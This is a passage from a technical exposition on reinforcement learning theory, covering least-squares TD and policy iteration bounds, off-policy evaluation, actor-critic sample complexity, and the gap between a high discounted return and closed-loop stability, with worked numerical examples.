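Σ φ(X_t)[r_t + γφ(X_{t+1})ᵀα − φ(X_t)ᵀα] = 0.

The bracket is the temporal difference of TD learning. The equation is linear in α, so it has the form Aα = b, with A = Σ φ(X_t)(φ(X_t) − γφ(X_{t+1}))ᵀ and b = Σ φ(X_t)r_t. TD learning with the same features takes small steps towards the same solution. LSTD solves for it directly from the whole batch and needs no learning rate, but it stores a d × d matrix, which has a million entries for 1,000 features. *Concentration bounds for temporal difference learning with linear function approximation* (2013) shows that applying stochastic approximation to random samples from the batch approximates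 LSTD with less computation and preserves its overall convergence rate.

If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others, LSTD gives the same values as a model estimated from the data. Suppose the operator of the starter machine follows the best policy and three of eight presses start the machine. The estimate v for the off state then solves v = 0.8(⅜·5 + ⅝·v), so v = 3, while the true value is 2.5.

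Choosing the weights that minimize the squared temporal differences gives wrong values even with unlimited data. For the starter machine, with equally many transitions from each state, this method gives the on state a value of 3.5 instead of 5. The squared error includes variance from the random next state, so minimizing it distorts the values to reduce that variance. LSTD instead multiplies each temporal difference by the features of the current state. These features are uncorrelated with the noise in the next state, so the noise averages out. Statisticians call features used this way instrumental variables.

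### A variant that always has a solution

The matrix A can be singular, for example if two features are equal at every visited state. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos, 2012) analyses a variant called pathwise LSTD that avoids this problem. Pathwise LSTD treats the last state of the trajectory as if no reward followed it.

The pathwise Bellman operator acts on lists of n numbers, one for each visited state. It replaces the t-th number with r_t plus γ times the next number, and the last with r_n alone. Shifting a list by one place cannot increase its root-mean-square size, so the operator multiplies the root-mean-square distance between any two lists by at most γ. The algorithm then projects the result onto the lists that the features can represent, which never increases a distance. The combined map is therefore a contraction with exactly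 one fixed point, the list of estimated values at the visited states. If several weight vectors produce this list, the algorithm chooses the smallest.

The artificial ending adds a small bias. With a single constant feature and a reward of 1 at every step, the estimate after n steps is n/(n(1−γ)+γ). At γ = 0.9, the true value is 10, and the estimate is 9.17 after 100 steps and 9.91 after 1,000.

### The error at the visited states

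Let ‖·‖ₙ be the root-mean-square size over the n visited states, L the largest absolute value of any feature, and V_max the largest possible value. Let ν be the smallest positive eigenvalue of the average of φ(X_t)φ(X_t)ᵀ over the trajectory. It is small if some combination of features hardly varies from zero in the data. Theorem 1 then states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

‖V̂ − V^π‖ₙ ≤ ‖V^π − ΠV^π‖ₙ/√(1−γ²) + (γV_max L/(1−γ))·√(d/ν)·(√(8·ln(2d/δ)/n) + 1/n),

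where ΠV^π is the best approximation to V^π that the features allow.

The first term is the approximation error, which more data cannot remove. Without noise, the LSTD error has two perpendicular parts. One, of size a, cannot be removed by any choice of weights. The other lies in the span of the features, and the contraction limits its size to γ times the total error e. By Pythagoras's theorem, e² ≤ a² + γ²e², so e ≤ a/√(1−γ²). At γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying a is 2.3. The main theorem of the conference version, *Finite-Sample Analysis of LSTD* (Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos, 2010), has a factor of 10 instead because it adds the sizes of the two parts.

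The second term is the estimation error. The noise has the same form as in tabular TD learning, so its product with any one feature, summed over time, is again a martingale, and the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bounds it. The bound must hold for all d sums at once, which puts the factor d inside the logarithm. When the sums are small, the error in the fitted values is also small, by an amount that depends on the eigenvalue ν.

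Suppose d = 10, ν = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and features and rewards are at most 1. These numbers fit a state space divided into ten equally visited cells, with one indicator feature per cell. The estimation term is then as follows.

| Transitions | γ = 0.9, values up to 10 | γ = 0.99, values up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 6.2 | 685 |
| 10⁸ | 0.62 | 69 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.062 | 6.9 |

At γ = 0.9, the bound says nothing useful below about 390,000 transitions, because the estimation term alone then exceeds the largest possible value.

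When rewards reach 1, the number of transitions required grows as the fourth power of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). *Least-Squares Methods for Policy Iteration* (Buşoniu, Lazaric and colleagues, 2012) gives the rough sample size as (1−γ)^−2·V_max²L²d/ε². The factor 1/(1−γ) in front of the estimation term accounts for only two of the four powers, and the other two come from V_max, which is itself 1/(1−γ). The Azuma-Hoeffding argument gave the same power for tabular TD learning, because both analyses measure the noise by its range and not by its variance.

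The bound can be very loose. Suppose that γ = 0.9, each step leads to one of the ten cells at random, and half the cells give a reward of 1. The values of any two cells then differ by at most 1, although V_max is 10. The typical error after a million transitions, calculated from the variance of the noise, is about 0.005, less than a thousandth of the bound of 6.2.

The root-mean-square error can also be small even when errors at rarely visited states are large. A root-mean-square error of 0.62 is compatible with an error of 6.2 at states that make up 1% of the trajectory.

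### When the features cannot represent the value

Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright (2020) proved in *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the factor on the approximation error. Their lower bound applies when the number of states is much larger than the square of the number of samples. Independent samples then rarely include the same state twice, so they contain almost no information about the part of the value function that the features miss.

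On many problems the factor is much smaller. For a reversible Markov chain, meaning one whose long-run behaviour looks the same forwards and backwards, the best possible factor on the squared error is

1 + max (γ² − λ²)/(1−λ)²,

where the maximum runs over the eigenvalues λ of a d × d matrix that describes how the discounted features evolve. If the features of the next state are uncorrelated with the present ones, every λ is zero and the factor is 1 + γ², which never exceeds 2. An eigenvalue of γ² gives the worst case, 1/(1−γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99. In simulations of random walks on one kind of random graph, Mou and colleagues found that the factor stayed small however close γ came to 1. On graphs that link only nearby points, where the walk moves slowly from region to region, it grew much larger.

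### A state that never returns

Theorem 1 does not assume that the trajectory has a stationary distribution. Lazaric and colleagues illustrate this in Remark 4 with a Markov chain on the real line that always moves right, so it never visits a state twice. They assume that the value function is bounded, that the features can represent it exactly, and that the features vary enough along the trajectory to keep ν above a positive constant. The error at the visited states then falls as 1/√n.

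This is surprising because the algorithm observes only one random next state from each state. In a table, a single observation would leave each entry almost as noisy as the observation. With features, however, every transition contributes to the same d weights. The noise has mean zero at every state, so it averages out along the trajectory even if the states are far apart, and the algorithm can learn the value of one state without many samples near it.

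For example, let the state be a whole number that increases by 1 or 2 at each step with equal probability, and let the reward be 1 at even numbers and 0 at odd ones. One feature marks the even numbers and another marks the odd ones. At γ = 0.9, the even states have value 5.5 and the odd states 4.5. Each feature is active about half the time, so ν is about 0.5, and for δ = 0.05 the bound on the error is 1.1 after a million steps and 0.11 after 100 million. By then the state has reached about 150 million, and it keeps growing without bound even though the value estimates are accurate.

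The tabular bounds for a single trajectory would exclude this chain, because no state has a positive long-run frequency. LSTD can evaluate its policy because the features omit the position and keep only what the reward depends on. Such a guarantee therefore cannot show that a closed loop is stable, since it also holds for a loop whose state diverges.

The example needs an unbounded state space. Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Sample Complexity in Sequential Decision-Making*, defines decision processes on bounded state spaces when presenting the later version of this work, but the proof of Theorem 1 uses only bounded rewards and features. That proof does not cover quadratic stage costs on an unbounded state space. Tu and Recht (2017) analyse this case for linear systems in *Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*.

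### From visited states to the whole state space

To bound the error at states outside the trajectory, Lazaric and colleagues add the assumptions that the policy's trajectory has a stationary distribution and that the dependence between parts of the trajectory decays exponentially with the time separating them (exponential β-mixing). They also clip the estimates at ±V_max, because a linear function that fits the data well can take extreme values elsewhere. The new bound applies to the root-mean-square error under the stationary distribution.

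With unlimited data, the remaining error is at most 4√2/√(1−γ²) times the smallest error achievable with the features. At γ = 0.9 this factor is 13, compared with 2.3 at the visited states. The estimation error still falls as 1/√n, but with ω, the corresponding eigenvalue under the stationary distribution, in place of the eigenvalue ν of the data.

This replacement requires enough data to show that the features are linearly independent on the trajectory. If ω = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the mixing coefficient after i steps is at most e^−i, the condition in the conference version requires about 900,000 transitions, and more if mixing is slower.

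*Rate of Convergence and Error Bounds for LSTD(λ)* (2014) extends the 1/√n rate to LSTD(λ), the least-squares counterpart of TD(λ). A larger λ, which gives more weight to long look-aheads, reduces the worst-case factor multiplying the approximation error.

### Improving the policy repeatedly

To find better policies, policy iteration estimates the values of the current policy, switches to the greedy policy for those estimates, and repeats. If the estimates are exact, the new policy is never worse than the old one. As Ghavamzadeh argues, taking the greedy action once and then following the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. Taking greedy actions for two steps is at least as good as for one, and so on, until the greedy policy has replaced the old one entirely.

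In the starter machine, always waiting is worth 5 when the machine is on and 0 when it is off. Pressing once while the machine is off and always waiting afterward is worth 0.8 × ¼ × 5 = 1, more than the 0 from waiting. The greedy policy therefore presses when the machine is off and waits when it is on, so one round of policy iteration finds the optimal policy.

Least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which Lagoudakis and Parr introduced in 2003, uses LSTD for the evaluation step. Its errors can build up over the rounds. Suppose that each evaluation has a sup-norm error of at most ε, and let D be the largest gap between the current policy's value and the optimum. In the next round the gap is at most

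γD + 2γε/(1−γ).

In the long run, the loss is therefore at most 2γε/(1−γ)², or 180ε at γ = 0.9. A single greedy step from an estimate of Q* loses at most 20ε. The policies may also cycle forever, although every policy in the cycle meets the bound.

LSTD bounds the root-mean-square error, so the argument needs a version for that kind of error. Buşoniu and colleagues use one from Antos and co-authors (2008). With rewards up to 1, the loss after K rounds is at most

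(4γ/(1−γ)²)·(√C·e + γ^((K−1)/2)).

Here e is the largest root-mean-square Bellman error over all rounds. The Bellman error is the difference between a value estimate and the result of applying the policy's Bellman operator to it. This error is at most 1+γ times the error of the value estimate. The constant C, called a concentrability coefficient, limits how much more likely a set of states can be under the policies in question than under the distribution used to measure e.

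At γ = 0.9, the first factor is 360, and the term with K falls below 1 after 113 rounds. Even if all the distributions matched perfectly and the features were exact, keeping the loss from estimation errors to 1 would require a value error of about 0.0015 in every round. For the example with ten features, the estimation term of Theorem 1 falls to this level after about 2 × 10¹³ transitions per round. The estimation error and its amplification each contribute a factor of (1−γ)^−2 to the loss, so the required data grow as the eighth power of the effective horizon.

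These bounds also assume that each round collects new data with the current policy and evaluates that policy accurately before improving it. In practice, many programs improve the policy after only a few transitions. Buşoniu and colleagues report that these variants, called optimistic, often work well but are poorly understood in theory.

### What every greedy policy must satisfy

Policy improvement can fail when LSTD uses data from the current policy. If that policy stays in a small part of the state space, LSTD may estimate its value accurately there but have arbitrarily large errors elsewhere. The greedy improvement step compares actions that may lead outside that region, so it can choose a very bad policy.

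To rule this out, the LSPI theorem assumes that there is a distribution μ over states and a constant κ with

μ(·) ≤ κρ^π(·)

for every policy π that is greedy with respect to some clipped function of the features, where ρ^π is the stationary distribution of π. An error measured under ρ^π then grows by at most √κ when measured under μ. The assumption covers every greedy policy that some choice of weights could produce, including policies that the algorithm never tries.

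The theorem therefore applies only if each of these policies forms a closed loop with a stationary distribution. This is a strong assumption on an unstable plant. The weights can have either sign, so the set normally includes policies that favour large deviations. On the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with inputs of at most 1 in size, such a policy soon pushes the state beyond 1 in size. No allowed input can then bring it back, so the loop has no stationary distribution. The theorem thus assumes that no policy in the set lets the state diverge.

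The assumption also fails, or holds only with a very large κ, for policies that control the plant well. Suppose a good policy gives the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), where w is normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The state has a stationary standard deviation of 0.12. If μ is uniform between −1 and 1, κ must be about 3 × 10¹⁵, because the state is almost never near 1 or −1 under this policy. Without noise, the state converges to zero and no finite κ works for this μ.

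The plant with restarts from the previous section shows that a larger κ does not mean worse control. Let μ be uniform over the plant's seven deviations from 1 to 64, and let the operator restart it at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A policy that never corrects visits all seven deviations regularly and satisfies the assumption with κ = 13/7, but the plant shuts down every 6.5 steps on average. A policy that always corrects keeps the deviation at 1, so it violates the assumption.

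Bellman residual minimisation does not need this assumption. It draws states from a distribution that the user chooses, and corrects the bias of squared temporal differences by drawing two independent next states from each state. Its policy bound has an estimation error of order (d/n)^(1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for LSTD. It also requires a simulator, because a physical plant cannot return to exactly the same state for a second draw.

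### Data from a different policy

LSPI needs less data if it can reuse one stored batch to evaluate every new policy. Yu proved in 2010 that a slightly modified LSTD converges with such off-policy data, but in 2012 Buşoniu and colleagues still described a finite-sample bound as an open question.

Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, determined when linear estimators can evaluate a policy from offline data. They assume that the features can represent Q^π exactly and that the samples are independent. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data, where φ now describes a state-action pair, and Σ′ the average of φ times the next pair's features. LSTD succeeds if Σ and I − γΣ⁻¹Σ′ are both invertible. If either is not, no method in the broad class that uses only averages of products of features and rewards can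 succeed, even with unlimited data.

Their error bound replaces the effective horizon with a factor that depends on the problem. For example, a state might repeat with probability 0.7 and otherwise lead to a zero-reward state that the process never leaves. If all the data come from the first state, the factor is 1/(1−0.7γ), which never exceeds 3.4. At γ = 0.99 it is 3.3, while the effective horizon is 100.

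The condition is weaker than the one for fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits the features to the reward plus γ times the previous estimate. Suppose that one state always leads to a second, which always leads back to itself, and that a single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. If 90% of the data come from the first state and γ = 0.9, each round of fitted Q-iteration multiplies estimation errors by 1.52, so 20 rounds multiply them by about 4,500. LSTD solves the equation directly and amplifies errors by a factor of about 2. With the same 90% split, however, LSTD's equation has no unique solution at γ = 13/22, or about 0.59, so Perdomo and colleagues are not quite correct in stating that LSTD works in this example for every γ and every split of the data.

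The most recent bound also removes the smallest eigenvalue. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound the error in a policy's expected return from a given starting distribution by a constant times

(V_max/(1−γ))·√(Ĉ(d + log(1/δ))/n).

Ĉ, which the user can compute from the data, measures how well the data cover the features that the policy is likely to produce from its starting states. In the tabular case with unlimited data, it becomes the sum of μ^π(s,a)²/μ^D(s,a), where μ^π gives the policy's discounted visit frequencies and μ^D gives the frequencies in the data. If the two agree, the sum is 1, even if some cells are very rare. Lowering the frequency of one of the ten cells from 0.1 to one in a million in both leaves the sum unchanged but multiplies the estimation term of Theorem 1 by 316.

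The bound for ten features at γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05 is 0.36 after a million independent samples, with Ĉ and the unspecified constant both set to 1. The older bound of 6.2 is not directly comparable, because it concerns the values at all visited states and allows data from one trajectory. The number of samples needed still grows as the fourth power of the effective horizon. Amortila and colleagues note that they could have replaced V_max with a variance, but chose the simpler form.

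Both analyses apply ideas from control theory to the features, not to the plant. The matrix Σ⁻¹Σ′ defines a linear system that predicts the next features from the current ones. Perdomo and colleagues call a problem stable if this system, with each step multiplied by γ, converges to zero. They then use a Lyapunov function to bound the error of fitted Q-iteration. In the two-state example, the predicted feature grows by 69% per step, although the real one never exceeds 2. In the chain of whole numbers that always moves right, the discounted features converge to zero and have a Lyapunov function, even though the state grows without limit.

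## Batch actor-critic methods

Least-squares policy iteration replaces the whole policy in each round, so a tiny change in the value estimates can switch the policy from never taking an action to always taking it. Actor-critic methods change the policy gradually. The actor is a policy π_θ whose action probabilities depend smoothly on a parameter vector θ, and the critic is an estimate of that policy's values. In the batch version, the program collects transitions under the current policy and fits the critic to them, for example by LSTD. It then moves θ a small step in the direction that should increase the return according to the critic, and collects a new batch.

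### The policy gradient

Let J(θ) be the expected discounted return of π_θ from a given distribution of starting states. Its gradient ∇J(θ) points in the direction in which the return rises fastest. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and co-authors published in 2000, gives the formula

∇J(θ) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[Q^π(s,a) ∇log π_θ(a|s)].

The average is over the state-action pairs that the policy visits, with weight (1−γ)γ^t on a visit after t steps. Moving θ along the score, ∇log π_θ(a|s), makes action a more likely in state s. The formula contains no derivatives of the transition probabilities, so a program can estimate the gradient from observed transitions.

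In each state, the average score over the policy's actions is zero because the action probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting V^π(s) from Q^π(s,a) therefore leaves the gradient unchanged. The difference is the advantage of the action. If the critic's values are correct, the temporal difference r + γV(s′) − V(s) is an unbiased estimate of the advantage, so many actor-critic methods learn only V.

Suppose the operator of the starter machine always waits when it is on and presses with probability p = 1/(1+e^−θ) when it is off. The off state is then worth 5p/(1+p). At p = 1/2 this is 1.67, with pressing worth 2 and waiting worth 1.33. If the machine starts off, its discounted number of visits to the off state is 3.33, and the gradient is

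3.33 × p(1−p) × (2 − 1.33) = 0.56.

### Critic error and batch size

If the critic overestimates waiting by 1, the last factor becomes 2 − 2.33. The estimated gradient is then −0.28, and the actor learns to press less often. If the critic overestimates both actions by 1, the errors cancel. In general, if the critic's root-mean-square error over the visited pairs is e and every score vector has norm at most G, the bias of the estimated gradient is at most Ge/(1−γ).

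Sampling adds noise to the gradient estimate even when the critic is exact. In the machine example, an estimate from a single transition has a standard deviation of 1.7, three times the gradient, mainly because the rare successful press produces a large temporal difference. Averaging 100 independent transitions reduces the standard deviation to 0.17. A larger batch for the actor does not reduce the bias of 0.83 from the faulty critic. Reducing that bias requires better data or a better class of functions for the critic.

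Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Actor-Critic Algorithm*, studied a batch method whose critic comes from a class of nonlinear functions. They showed that at any limit point of the actor's parameters, the norm of the gradient is close to zero, with an error corresponding to the statistical rate of policy evaluation. This fits the calculation above, since an actor that follows a biased gradient stops where the true gradient and the bias cancel. With a linear critic and unlimited samples, the result reduces to the classical convergence theorem for online actor-critic. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, note that the 2018 analysis assumes independent samples and a critic that minimises its average loss on them.

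Three of the same researchers analysed the error of fitted Q-iteration run jointly by a team of agents in *Finite-Sample Analysis For Decentralized Batch Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018). Each agent observes the state and all actions but only its own reward, and exchanges information with its neighbours. The error relative to the optimal action values has separate terms for the function class, the number of samples per iteration and the number of iterations. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that agents may not reach exact agreement in finite time, which causes further error.

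For a single agent and a fixed policy, the error of each fit accumulates over the rounds as in phased Q-learning, by a factor of at most the effective horizon. Each fit has approximation error, which comes from the limits of the function class, and sampling error. A richer class reduces the approximation error but usually needs more samples to control the sampling error.

### How long until the gradient is small

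Later work also bounds the time the actor needs, usually as the number of samples until the squared norm of the gradient is at most ε plus a remainder due to the critic's function class. In an early analysis by Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro, the actor takes about ε^−2 updates and the critic uses t new samples at update t, for a total of about ε^−4 samples. Wu and colleagues point out that this wastes data, because each new critic starts from scratch although the policy has hardly changed.

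Their own algorithm keeps the critic and updates both parts after every transition. The actor's learning rate falls like t^−σ and the critic's like t^−ν, with ν smaller than σ, so the actor moves on a slower timescale. At each step the actor shifts the critic's target by about t^−σ, and the critic closes a fraction of about t^−ν of the gap. It therefore lags behind by about t^−(σ−ν). Without logarithms, the squared gradient is at most of order

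t^−(1−σ) + t^−ν + t^−2(σ−ν).

The first term comes from the actor's slow progress, the second from noise in the critic, and the third from the critic's lag behind the actor. With σ = 3/5 and ν = 2/5, all three terms decrease as t^(−2/5), so the algorithm needs about ε^(−2.5) samples to reduce them to order ε.

Batches improve the sample complexity to ε^−2. In *Improving Sample Complexity Bounds for (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Xu, Wang and Liang, 2020), each actor update uses a batch of about 1/ε transitions, and before it the critic runs about log(1/ε) TD updates on batches of similar size. Averaging reduces the noise enough for the actor to use a constant learning rate and need only about 1/((1−γ)²ε) updates. The total number of transitions is of order log(1/ε)/((1−γ)²ε²), which is 10⁶ at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 if we ignore the logarithm and constants. Xu and colleagues also prove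 that correlation within a batch from one trajectory does not worsen this rate. They multiply the return by 1−γ, which makes the gradient smaller, so their powers of the effective horizon are not comparable with those for Q-learning.

Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, reach ε^−2, up to logarithms, with one transition per update and learning rates for actor and critic in a constant ratio. The critic can keep up because its target moves more slowly as the gradient shrinks. In a simplified version of their argument, let Z be the average squared critic error, G the average squared gradient and a the noise, which is of order 1/√T after T steps. The two errors feed each other:

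Z ≤ a + l√(ZG) and G ≤ a + k√(ZG).

If lk is below 1, multiplying the inequalities shows that √(ZG) is of order a, and therefore so are both errors. The constant l is proportional to the ratio of the actor's learning rate to the critic's, so a small enough ratio satisfies the condition. Control engineers use the same reasoning, called a small-gain argument, to show that two connected systems do not amplify each other's disturbances. Here the two systems are sets of estimates, not a plant and its controller. The full proof includes a third error because Chen and Zhao maximise the average reward per step, which they must estimate.

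*Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the rate to deep networks with continuous states and actions. The analysis requires the critic's weights to stay within a fixed distance of their random starting values and the network's inputs to have norm at most 1. In the paper's experiments, a linear critic failed to approximate the value function even for a simple pendulum.

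### What a small gradient means

A point where the gradient is zero is called a stationary point, and it need not be a maximum. The function

J(θ) = 16θ³ − 18θ² − 3θ⁴

has its highest value, 27, at θ = 3. Its derivative is −12θ(θ−1)(θ−3), so gradient ascent with small steps from any start below 1 ends at θ = 0, where J is 0. The gradient there is exactly zero and the loss is 27.

A small gradient can also be misleading when there is no false peak. If an operator presses on only 2% of the steps when the machine is off, the gradient is 0.094. Its square is 0.009, which meets a requirement of ε = 0.01, but the off state is worth 0.10 instead of 2.5. The gradient is small because the operator rarely tries the better action.

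A bound on the gradient limits the loss if J satisfies an inequality called gradient domination. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, use a version for softmax policies with a separate parameter for each state-action pair:

J* − J(θ) ≤ (√S · C/c) · ‖∇J(θ)‖.

Here J* is the optimal return, and c is the smallest probability that the policy gives to an optimal action in any state during training. C is the largest ratio, over all states, of the discounted visit frequency under an optimal policy to that under the current policy. C is finite if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Meeting this condition on a plant means starting some runs at large deviations.

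The constants can be large. With 100 equally likely starting states, four actions and γ = 0.9, C can be as large as 1,000. A uniformly random policy has c = 1/4, so the inequality bounds the loss only by 40,000 times the gradient norm. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires a squared gradient norm of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which at a rate of ε^−2 takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ samples before any other constants are included. If c falls during training, even more samples are needed.

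Since the inequality involves the gradient norm and not its square, reducing the loss to ε requires a squared gradient norm of order ε². A method that needs ε^−2 samples to reduce the squared gradient norm to ε therefore needs ε^−4 samples to reduce the loss to ε.

### Rates to an optimal policy

One way to avoid this penalty is to follow the natural gradient, which is the gradient multiplied by the inverse of the average product of the score with itself. For the operator who presses 2% of the time, this removes the small factor p(1−p) and raises the gradient from 0.094 to 4.9. Xu and colleagues prove that their batch method with this update reaches a loss of ε, plus remainders that depend on how well the actor and critic classes fit the problem, after about log(1/ε)/((1−γ)⁴ε³) samples.

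For finite tables, results from 2025 and 2026 reduced the exponent of 1/ε for ordinary policy gradients from 4 to 3 and then to 2, which no algorithm can improve. Kumar and colleagues obtain ε^−2 by reducing the critic's noise. Their critic evaluates each sampled transition with both its current and its previous table, so most of the noise in the difference cancels, much as in variance-reduced Q-learning. The critic draws these transitions from a buffer that holds a fixed fraction of all past data. Worst-case memory therefore grows with time, though Kumar and colleagues expect a fixed-size buffer to work in practice.

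The actor update also requires states sampled with the discounted weights in the gradient formula. A program can sample such a state by stopping a run with probability 1−γ at each step and keeping the last state. Kumar and colleagues instead describe keeping a state chosen uniformly at random from the run, but this would pick the starting state too often. With γ = 0.9, it would pick the starting state about 26% of the time instead of 10%.

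Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε^−2 Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, reach the same exponent from a single trajectory, up to a logarithm. A fixed behaviour policy collects the data. At each step the actor moves its action probabilities a fraction ω of the way towards a greedy or nearly greedy policy for the critic's current table. If D is the largest gap between Q* and the action values of the current policy, and the critic's largest error is e, a fully greedy target gives

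D(next) ≤ (1 − ω(1−γ))D + 2ωe/(1−γ).

The proof uses the contraction of the Bellman operator, so it does not need to consider stationary points of J. With a constant critic error, the gap settles at no more than 2e/(1−γ)², which is nearly the same bound as for least-squares policy iteration.

The bound depends poorly on everything except ε. For the better of the two critics that Hamza and Chen analyse, the required number of samples grows as the 14th power of the effective horizon. For the starter machine under the coin-flip policy, the factors that do not involve ε multiply to about 10¹⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁵ in the seven-power bound for phased Q-learning with a simulator. Hamza and Chen think the dependence on these factors can probably be improved.

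| Method | Quantity brought down to ε | Samples, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| New critic for every actor update | squared gradient | ε^−4 |
| Wu and colleagues, two timescales | squared gradient | ε^−2.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, batches | squared gradient | ε^−2 |
| Chen and Zhao, one timescale | squared gradient | ε^−2 |
| Xu and colleagues, natural gradient | loss of return | ε^−3 |
| Kumar and colleagues, momentum and buffer | loss of return | ε^−2 |
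| Hamza and Chen, fixed behaviour policy | largest loss over all pairs | ε^−2 |

### Ergodicity under every policy

The three stationary-point analyses from 2020 to 2022 in the table all assume that rewards are bounded, that scores are bounded and change smoothly with θ, and that the critic's function class approximates the values of every policy with a bounded error. Wu and colleagues and Chen and Zhao also require that no combination of features has a temporal difference that vanishes on average. This excludes features that can represent a constant, because a constant does not change from one state to the next. Tabular critics can represent constants, so these two theorems do not cover them.

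The most demanding assumption is that the policy for every θ is uniformly ergodic. The trajectory bounds for Q-learning required this of only one behaviour policy. After t steps, the state distribution must be within mρ^t of the policy's stationary distribution, with the same constants m and ρ < 1 for all policies and starting states. Hamza and Chen object that this is circular, because checking it requires control over the sequence of policies whose convergence the theorem is meant to prove. They assume only that some policy can take the system from any state to any other, as Nanda and Chen do for Q-learning.

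Suppose an actor learns the gain k in u = −kx for the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with small Gaussian noise added at each step. The closed loop multiplies the deviation by 2−k, so a stationary distribution exists only for k between 1 and 3. Mixing becomes arbitrarily slow as k approaches either limit. At k = 1.01, for example, a deviation takes 69 steps to halve. A common ρ therefore exists only if k is confined to a smaller range, such as 1.1 to 2.9, and choosing that range requires knowing in advance which gains stabilise the plant.

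Even k = 1.5 fails the condition if the state can be any real number. This loop halves the deviation at each step, but it needs about 20 steps to reduce a deviation of a million to 1, and more for larger deviations, so no single m covers every starting state. Chen and Zhao allow unbounded state spaces, but their ergodicity assumption excludes this well-controlled loop.

Restarts can instead make an unstable loop satisfy the condition. In the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, the actor's next state comes from the starting distribution with probability 1−γ and from the plant otherwise. Two trajectories with different starting states can share each restart and continue identically after it. The influence of the starting state therefore fades at least as fast as γ^t, even with k = 0.5, where the deviation grows by half at every step between restarts. The critic's transitions include no restarts,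 so the assumption still requires the plant itself to mix under every policy. On a physical plant, each restart also requires returning the system to a starting state, on average once every 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

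## Why a high discounted return does not imply a stable system

Every guarantee so far concerns the accuracy of value estimates, the size of a gradient or a policy's discounted return. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, object that finite-sample results for Q-learning, least-squares temporal-difference learning and batch actor-critic leave closed-loop stability "missing and unaddressed". They add that finite-sample work on stochastic approximation studies whether the learning process converges, not whether the system's states do. Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021), in *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, had already warned that plain reinforcement learning controllers do not guarantee stability, which limits their use in industry.

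The objection describes the theorems correctly. Anything like stability that appears in them is usually an assumption, such as the stationary distribution that the trajectory bounds require. The least-squares bound holds even for a chain that moves right forever. This gap matters because a policy can have a nearly optimal return without stabilising the system, as two small examples show. In the second, even the exactly optimal policy is unstable.

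### A small loss of return and a certain failure

In a finite table the state cannot grow without limit, so the closest counterpart of instability is reaching a set of states that the system should never enter. *Stabilization Learning* (Quan, 2026) includes such a set in its problem definition, which requires the state to converge to a desired set and never enter a "barrier space". Stability is the primary goal in this framework and optimality is secondary, the reverse of the usual order in reinforcement learning.

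Suppose a plant earns a reward of 1 per step until it fails, and a failed plant earns nothing from then on. With γ = 0.99, a policy that never fails has a return of 100. If a policy instead fails with probability p at each step, its return V satisfies V = 1 + γ(1−p)V, so

V = 1/(1 − γ + γp).

For a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁵ per step, the expected discounted return is 99.9, a loss of only 0.1. Yet the probability of surviving t steps is (1−p)^t, which tends to zero, so the plant eventually fails with probability 1. At one step per second, it lasts 28 hours on average, and about one plant in 400 would still be running after a week.

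For small p, the loss is roughly p/(1−γ)². A guarantee that the loss is at most ε therefore rules out only failure probabilities above about ε(1−γ)², so no positive ε can rule out failure entirely. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this threshold is one failure in 10,000 steps. The data required grow as 1/ε², so guaranteeing an average time to failure ten times as long takes a hundred times as many transitions.

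In this example an exactly optimal policy never fails, but only because avoiding the risk does not reduce the reward. If avoiding it lowers the reward to 0.998 per step, the safe policy has a return of 99.8 and the one that eventually fails has 99.9. More data then lead the learner to the policy that fails. The safe policy has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.995.

Designers often respond by adding a penalty for failure. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the risky policy's return to 98.9, which corrects the ranking, but it also widens the range of rewards about a thousandfold. The sample bounds are stated for rewards between 0 and 1, so after rescaling, reaching the same absolute error requires about a million times as many transitions.

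### An optimal feedback that lets the state grow

The second example uses the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with stage cost x² + u². It comes from *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017). *discounted infinite horizon lqr* (online notes, 2017) derives the optimal feedback for general linear systems. The derivation takes a few lines in the scalar case.

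The smallest discounted cost from x has the form Px² for some number P. The Bellman equation is then

Px² = min [x² + u² + γP(2x+u)²],

where the minimum runs over u. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −(2γP/(1+γP))·x, and hence x(t+1) = (2/(1+γP))·x(t).

The loop is stable exactly when γP is greater than 1. To find P, substitute the optimal u back into the Bellman equation, which gives P = 1 + 4γP/(1+γP), and divide by γP:

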